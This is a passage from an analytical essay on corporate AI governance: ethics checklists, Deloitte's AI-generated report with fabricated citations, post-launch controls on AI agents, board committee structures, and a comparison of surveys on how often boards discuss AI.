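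The retirement entry is the one a company is most likely to leave blank, since few people launching a product want to discuss how it ends. It is also among the most useful. Once recruiters depend on a tool, removing it is far harder than rejecting it would have been, and someone who wants to remove it can cite a stopping rule written in advance.

### Checklists that nobody verifies

A team can fill in every box in that table and still get the answers wrong. *The Three Obstacles Slowing Responsible AI*, a 2025 MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East study based on interviews with more than 20 AI leaders, ethics officers and senior executives, found that this weakness was common. Companies published principles but rarely said who had to apply them, kept ethics apart from business decisions, and gave the work too few people and tools. One compliance officer said their company had no structured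 training or audits, "just a checklist that engineers and compliance teams review", and that nobody independent verified the answers. In some companies, the team that built a model also assessed its fairness.

Ammanath's project check asks the project's own team to imagine how it might fail. The team knows the system best, but it also wants the project to go ahead, which is a serious problem for the check. One practitioner told the researchers, "We're rewarded for shipping the model." In the recruiting example, the vendor and the head of HR would both prefer a ratio above 0.8, and either could get one by choosing a convenient year of applications. Someone who gains nothing from the purchase should choose the sample or repeat the count.

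Some of the companies had found partial remedies. A healthcare analytics company built its ethics checklist into its software release process, so no model could reach production until the team had validated the training data, consulted the people concerned and documented foreseeable harms. A financial services company named an ethics lead for each project, reasoning that "if it's everyone's job, it's no one's job". A Nordic energy company added awareness of a system's impact to the performance reviews of its data staff.

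Of these, the release process is the closest to what Ammanath recommends and the hardest to skip, though it ensures only that the team completes the form. The study is small, relies on what people said about their own employers, and didn't measure whether any of the remedies reduced harm. Still, its findings are more credible because they resemble what Ali's interviewees described two years earlier.

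### Does the advice work at Deloitte?

Kaye cited Deloitte's Pentagon contract and asked Ammanath whether anyone in such places actually asks what could go wrong. Ammanath replied that she thought she had a question from a Deloitte team about another government client waiting in her mailbox. Kaye wondered whether the teams then raised these points with the customer, especially the Pentagon, and what the real impact was.

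"I know the conversation is happening," Ammanath said. The teams describe what could go wrong and can tell the client they will add guardrails. She added that there was no single playbook and that her own part was mostly to start the conversation.

Ammanath's answer was candid, but it was about conversations, and Kaye had asked about results. A project that Deloitte had changed or turned down would have been much better evidence, though client confidentiality may have kept Ammanath from giving an example. Even so, a consultant who warns a client can't make the client listen, and Deloitte could lose money if the client leaves.

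Checks later failed at Deloitte Australia. The firm had written a report for the country's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations on the Targeted Compliance Framework, under which jobseekers can lose welfare payments if they don't meet certain requirements. According to Fortune (2025), the report, which the department published in July 2025, cited academic papers that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, noticed the errors and alerted the media. When a journalist's enquiry reached the department, a deputy secretary demanded an explanation from Deloitte by the end of the day.

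Deloitte had used AI to produce the report. It admitted that some footnotes and references were wrong but maintained, as Malay Mail (2025) reported, that the substance of the review still stood. According to CFO Dive, it refunded just over A$97,000, roughly 22% of a contract worth about A$440,000. On October 14, Deloitte (2025) apologized in writing to the head of the department.

One bad report is little evidence of the average quality of work at a firm with some 312,000 people, and its authors may never have taken the 2023 ethics course. But the failure is instructive because the right check was simply to look up each reference, which required neither a philosopher nor a fairness metric. The first person known to have done so worked for neither Deloitte nor the department. Most people would have agreed beforehand that AI can invent sources, so a project check that recorded this risk would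 have helped only if it also named the person responsible for looking up the references.

### Why AI agents need more than a check before launch

The procedure so far depends on a system continuing to do roughly what it did when a team examined and approved it. This is less likely with an AI agent, which carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction. According to MIT Sloan, Scotiabank has an automated ethics assistant, developed with Deloitte, that reviews each use case before deployment. Such a review can work well for a model that scores applications, but an agent may do things after launch that nobody described in the use case.

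Suppose the company replaces its recruiting tool with an agent that finds candidates, writes to them, books interviews and sends rejections. In the trial, its shortlist has a ratio of 0.9 and the committee approves it. The company then tells the agent to fill interview slots quickly, so it gives them to whoever replies first. People who work shifts or look after children during the day tend to reply later, and by spring far fewer women are getting interviews. The shortlist would still pass the original test, since the unfairness comes from scheduling, which the trial didn't include because the agent had not yet written to anyone.

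The company could repeat the trial more often, but it also needs controls that work while the agent is running. It could let the agent propose rejections and require a recruiter to send them. It could log every message and booking, and have HR compare the rates at each stage every week instead of every quarter. It should name someone who can switch the agent off without calling a meeting, and require a new project check whenever the agent gets a new tool, instruction or underlying model. All of this takes staff time, which reduces the saving that made the agent attractive, so the estimate of its return should include that time from the start.

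Few companies seem to have such controls. Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise*, published in January 2026, surveyed 3,235 business and technology leaders in 24 countries. By their own account, only about one company in five had a mature model for governing AI agents, and no outsider inspected the controls. One respondent might call a written policy mature, while another would expect live monitoring and a tested way to shut the agent down. Executives usually have more reason to overrate their companies than to underrate them, so the true share could well be lower. But a company that uses one agent to sort meeting notes may not need a mature governance model.

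## Giving the board its part

Executives have reason to overrate their own controls, so the board of directors has to be able to question what they report. The board oversees management but does not run the business. Ammanath described what she wants from directors in her November 2025 interview with Overby.

### What she asks directors to do

Ammanath said that boards need to "implement controls" on the company's use of AI, though she didn't name any. She suggested a subcommittee for AI, like those boards set up for audits or succession planning, because a group focused on one subject can keep up with a fast-changing technology. She said directors should also follow new regulation and experiment with AI models themselves.

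She has argued for years that directors need to know more about AI. Rockel (2023), in *How boards can get smart about A.I*, quoted her as saying that AI training for board members "should be mandated". She later said on Diligent's podcast for company directors, *AI leadership strategies for a changing world* (2025), that directors should learn what machine learning and computer vision are and start using AI tools in their own work, but needn't learn to program.

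Trying the tools is good advice, but directors handle confidential papers. Bob Profusek, a deal lawyer who sits on two boards, told Prince that a director who pastes an 80-page memo into a chatbot may break a confidentiality agreement. Many companies haven't told their directors what is allowed. Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026) reports a survey of company secretaries, in-house lawyers and similar staff that the firm ran with the Society for Corporate Governance in March and April 2026. Of 87 public companies, 47% did not expressly support using AI in board work, and 51% of the 72 that answered another question had no policy or guidance on it for directors. A company that wants its directors to experiment should first give them an approved tool. Until then, directors can practice on a letter to their son or mother, as Herman Bulls, another director, suggested to Prince.

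### The task force and the board committee

Ammanath also sees value in an AI task force, a group that often includes directors, executives and technical experts. She says it sets AI policies, ensures the company meets ethical and legal requirements, looks for business opportunities, manages risks and guides adoption.

A board committee normally consists of directors and supervises management on the board's behalf, whereas the task force helps to manage. A director on the task force can hear an engineer's doubts before several layers of managers have softened them. But if she helps to choose a recruiting tool that later turns out to reject too many women, she will have to judge her own decision. The company could avoid this by letting directors attend the task force without a vote, and by having the task force report to a committee that doesn't include those directors.

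### Six questions from Deloitte's roadmap

In the same interview Ammanath promoted the AI Governance Roadmap, which Deloitte published in 2025 as Deloitte's *Strategic governance of AI*. She said that "we" had developed it, but it is the firm's document, and its four named contacts don't include her. It divides the board's work into six areas, with several questions in each. A director of the company that bought the recruiting tool might ask these, adapted from Deloitte's:

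- Strategy: does the plan for AI say how fast the company will adopt it and how far it will depend on vendors?
- Risk: how much risk from AI has management decided to accept, and what would the company lose by not using it?
- Governance: which executive is responsible for AI, and who reports to the board about it?
- Performance: what would make management tell the board about a problem before the next scheduled update?
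- Talent: does the company have people who can evaluate and monitor the tool themselves?
- Culture and integrity: what has the company done to find and reduce bias in the tool?

Many of Deloitte's questions begin with "Does management have" or "Has management", so an executive can answer yes without elaborating. Directors would learn more by asking to see the strategy or the risk limits. The performance question is better because it can't be answered with a yes or no. If management replies that it will report within a week whenever the women's shortlisting rate falls below 80% of the men's, the board can later check whether it did.

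### Where oversight should sit

The roadmap sketches two structures. Where a company uses AI less extensively, the full board oversees the AI strategy and the existing committees divide up the rest. Where AI matters more, a risk, technology or AI committee takes the lead. The first structure can split a single problem between committees. In Deloitte's example, the audit committee handles vendor approval, while the compensation committee handles bias and the use of AI in hiring. The recruiting tool would fall to both, and each might assume the other had checked the shortlisting rates.

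Deloitte interviewed nine directors for *Navigating uncertainty*, which lists Ammanath as a contact, and they disagreed about where on the board AI should be handled. One thought that AI was moving too fast for a subcommittee and belonged with the full board. This makes sense for strategy, because a decision to rebuild the business around AI affects everything the board does. But a full board has many other subjects to cover, and AI can easily be left with ten minutes at the end of a long meeting.

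An audit committee is used to asking for evidence and dealing with outside auditors. One of the nine complained that such committees talk a lot about what can go wrong and rarely about what the company might miss by not using AI. Someone worried about harm would see the attention to what can go wrong as a strength. But audit committees mostly know financial and compliance risks, and a tool can treat applicants badly without affecting the accounts.

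A risk or technology committee may understand the systems better, but most companies would have to create a technology committee first. According to PwC, 17% of S&P 500 boards had one in 2026, up from 15% in 2021. IMD reports that JPMorgan's board oversees AI through both its risk and innovation committees, so that the people who discuss the opportunities aren't the only ones who discuss the dangers.

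A new AI subcommittee has the most time for the subject. One director said that some of their boards were setting up such subcommittees so that management wouldn't "let the urgent overwhelm the important". But the other directors may then stop paying attention. Ammanath seems aware of this danger, since she warned Prince against bolting on an "AI committee" and considering the job done. Her warning is compatible with her suggestion to Overby, provided that the subcommittee reports to a board that still discusses AI.

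The full board can reasonably keep strategy and give one committee, named in writing, the job of checking the controls. The audit committee would do for the packaging manufacturer that predicts machine failures. The company whose software ranks job applicants has a better case for a subcommittee, even if a small board limits it to two members.

### What boards actually do

Overby's article cites two Deloitte figures that together suggest very fast progress. In 2024, 45% of respondents said AI was not on their board's agenda. By April 2025, 70% of companies had AI policies, up from 13% in 2023.

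These numbers don't show a trend, because the two surveys asked different people different questions. The first number comes from Deloitte (2024), which surveyed 468 directors and executives in 57 countries between May and July 2024. The second comes from Deloitte's *Artificial intelligence (AI) revisited* (2025), a US survey of 80 public companies, of which 54 answered the question about policies. Most respondents to that survey were company secretaries, in-house lawyers and other governance staff. Management can write an AI policy without the board discussing it, so the same company could be in both the 45% and the 70%.

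The rise from 13% to 70% comes from a single series of surveys. The actual rise may be larger, because the 2023 figure of 13% also counted frameworks and codes of conduct, while the 70% counts only policies. But different companies may have answered each survey.

Ammanath told Overby that nearly two-thirds of companies brought AI to the board only as needed. In the April 2025 report, the figure was 59% of 56 companies. She also said that responsibility for AI was most often shared across the board, but the most common answer in the report was that neither the board nor any committee had express responsibility. She may have had another survey in mind. Still, it can be hard to tell whether a board shares the responsibility or has not assigned it at all.

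Deloitte's *Governance of AI* offers a fairer comparison with 2024, as it repeated the global survey in January and February 2025 with 695 people. The share who said AI was not on the agenda fell from 45% to 31%. The share who said their boards had little or no knowledge or experience of AI fell from 79%, the figure Ammanath cited to Prince, to 66%.

Two surveys published in 2026 came from outside Deloitte. One is Protiviti's *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* (2026), by another consultancy. The other, by a business school, is IESE's *More than half of boards of directors have yet to see significant* (2026). Both asked how often boards discuss AI, as Deloitte had:

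| Survey | Dates | Respondents | Boards that take up AI at every meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, global | May–July 2024 | 468 people | 14% |
| Deloitte, global | January–February 2025 | 695 people | 17% |
| Protiviti | Last quarter of 2025 | 772 people | 26% |
| IESE | October 2025–January 2026 | 130 companies | 15% |

Protiviti and IESE asked at about the same time and got quite different answers, so the small rise between Deloitte's two surveys could easily be due to who replied. In all four surveys, a minority of boards discussed AI at every meeting. IESE also found that 36% of boards took up AI challenges only once a year, and that 38% of respondents rated their board's involvement as low in areas such as AI strategy.

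Boards seem more likely to discuss AI than to have formal arrangements for overseeing it. In the *2025 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2025) by NACD, the US association of company directors, more than 62% of directors said their boards set aside time for the full board to discuss AI. But only 39% of Fortune 100 boards had any form of AI oversight, such as a committee or a director with AI expertise, according to McKinsey research cited in an April 2026 Axios article excerpted by Currier (2026).

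### Does governance make a company faster?

Ammanath says that AI governance "isn't purely about risk management" and also helps a company's leaders to innovate quickly. Governance could plausibly do this by sorting uses of AI by risk. Suppose a company considers 50 new uses a year, and each waits three weeks for a lawyer's opinion, for a total of 150 weeks. If the board then approves rules that let 40 harmless uses start at once and make the other ten wait eight weeks for a proper test, total waiting falls to 80 weeks. But those ten projects, which are the most likely to hurt someone, would each wait five weeks longer than before, so her claim can hold for the company as a whole without holding for them.

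The evidence is thin. Ammanath's example for Overby was a technology company whose AI sales application helped staff win bigger deals and close them sooner, but she didn't say what governance had contributed. According to TechIntelPro (2026), Protiviti found that organizations whose boards regularly discuss AI report higher returns from it. AI was on every board agenda at 63% of the high-return organizations and 13% of the low-return ones.

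That is a large gap, but the companies rated their own returns, and the cause could run the other way, because executives like to talk about AI, and directors like to hear about it, when it is making money. Discussing AI also isn't the same as controlling it, since a board that spent every meeting demanding a quicker rollout would still count as one that regularly discusses AI. Deloitte's 2025 global report contains a hint against the claim. It says more organizations were adopting AI, although their preparation had improved only in technology infrastructure and strategy, and seemingly not in risk and governance. This suggests companies can speed up adoption without governing AI better, at least for a while.

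### When speed and caution conflict

Boards are under pressure to push for faster AI adoption. In Deloitte's 2025 survey, 53% of respondents said their organization needed to adopt AI faster, up from 44% the year before. Yet 55% of the board members in IESE's survey believed that AI was not yet producing significant business value, which suggests that some of them should ask what faster adoption would achieve.

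Ammanath tells boards both to help managers move quickly and to restrain risk, but she doesn't say which should give way when the two conflict. On AI agents, she recommended "a balanced approach" to Overby, which gives a director little help when safety testing conflicts with the launch date. She came closer to an answer on the Diligent podcast, where she said that nobody can identify every side effect of an AI system, so leaders who don't understand the side effects have to choose whether to use AI in that setting at all. This makes refusal a legitimate choice, though she doesn't say when to refuse.

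Deloitte's 2025 global report asks directors whether rapid innovation and responsible use trade off against each other, but doesn't answer the question. The closest the roadmap comes to a method is defining the company's risk appetite, meaning how much risk it will accept in pursuit of its goals. EY, a rival firm, similarly advises boards to judge managers on the value they get from AI within an agreed risk appetite. Agreeing on this early helps. McKinsey's *The AI reckoning*, which draws on interviews with directors from 75 boards, warns that if the board and management haven't agreed on the company's approach to AI, oversight becomes "either superficial or paralyzing".

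Risk appetite works well for losses that the company will bear. A board can sensibly accept a 10% chance of wasting $1 million on a chatbot that customers ignore. But risk appetite works badly for harm to other people, such as job applicants, who never agreed to the company's risks. So the board should also decide in advance what the company will not do to outsiders, whatever the return.

For the cases in between, the board could ask whether the company can undo the harm. If a tool that drafts job advertisements has a fault, the company can release it on time and correct the advertisements later. A tool that sends rejections should wait for its test, because the best of the rejected applicants will have taken other jobs by the time anyone notices an error. The board also has to hear about the conflict, which is a good reason to let the chief AI ethics officer report to it directly, not through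 the executive who wants the launch.

### How an outsider could tell

An AI policy is weak evidence that a company checks its AI. In Deloitte's April 2025 survey, 70% of companies had a policy, but only 21% had internal auditors review AI and 19% carried out bias assessments. Boards also lacked basic information. Of the 50 companies that said what their boards regularly received, 88% mentioned updates on AI strategy, 56% risks, and 18% a list of the AI in use. Ammanath told Rockel in 2023 that the task was to understand where the organization uses AI and what ethics checks it has done. Directors would struggle to know either without a list of the AI in use.

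Investors, journalists and customers can't attend board meetings, but they can read a public company's committee charters, which are usually on its website. At least one should mention AI. The company should also be able to say roughly how many AI systems it runs and who is responsible for the important ones. Independent review of those systems is another good sign. One of Deloitte's nine directors expects outside reviews of AI to become normal, as they have for cybersecurity, particularly where companies say publicly that they meet a framework. If there is a review, outsiders should ask who chose the reviewer and whether the board saw the full findings.

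Another test is to ask someone far from headquarters. Bulls told Prince that companies should regularly check whether their AI policy has reached employees outside the head office. It hasn't if a branch manager doesn't know which tools staff may use or whom to call about a bad result.

The board would learn most by asking for an example of an AI project that the company delayed, changed or dropped because of its own checks. Ammanath's answer to Kaye didn't include one. The company should be able to say what was wrong and who made the decision. If it has run 50 AI projects and can't describe one that its checks altered, those checks probably have little effect.
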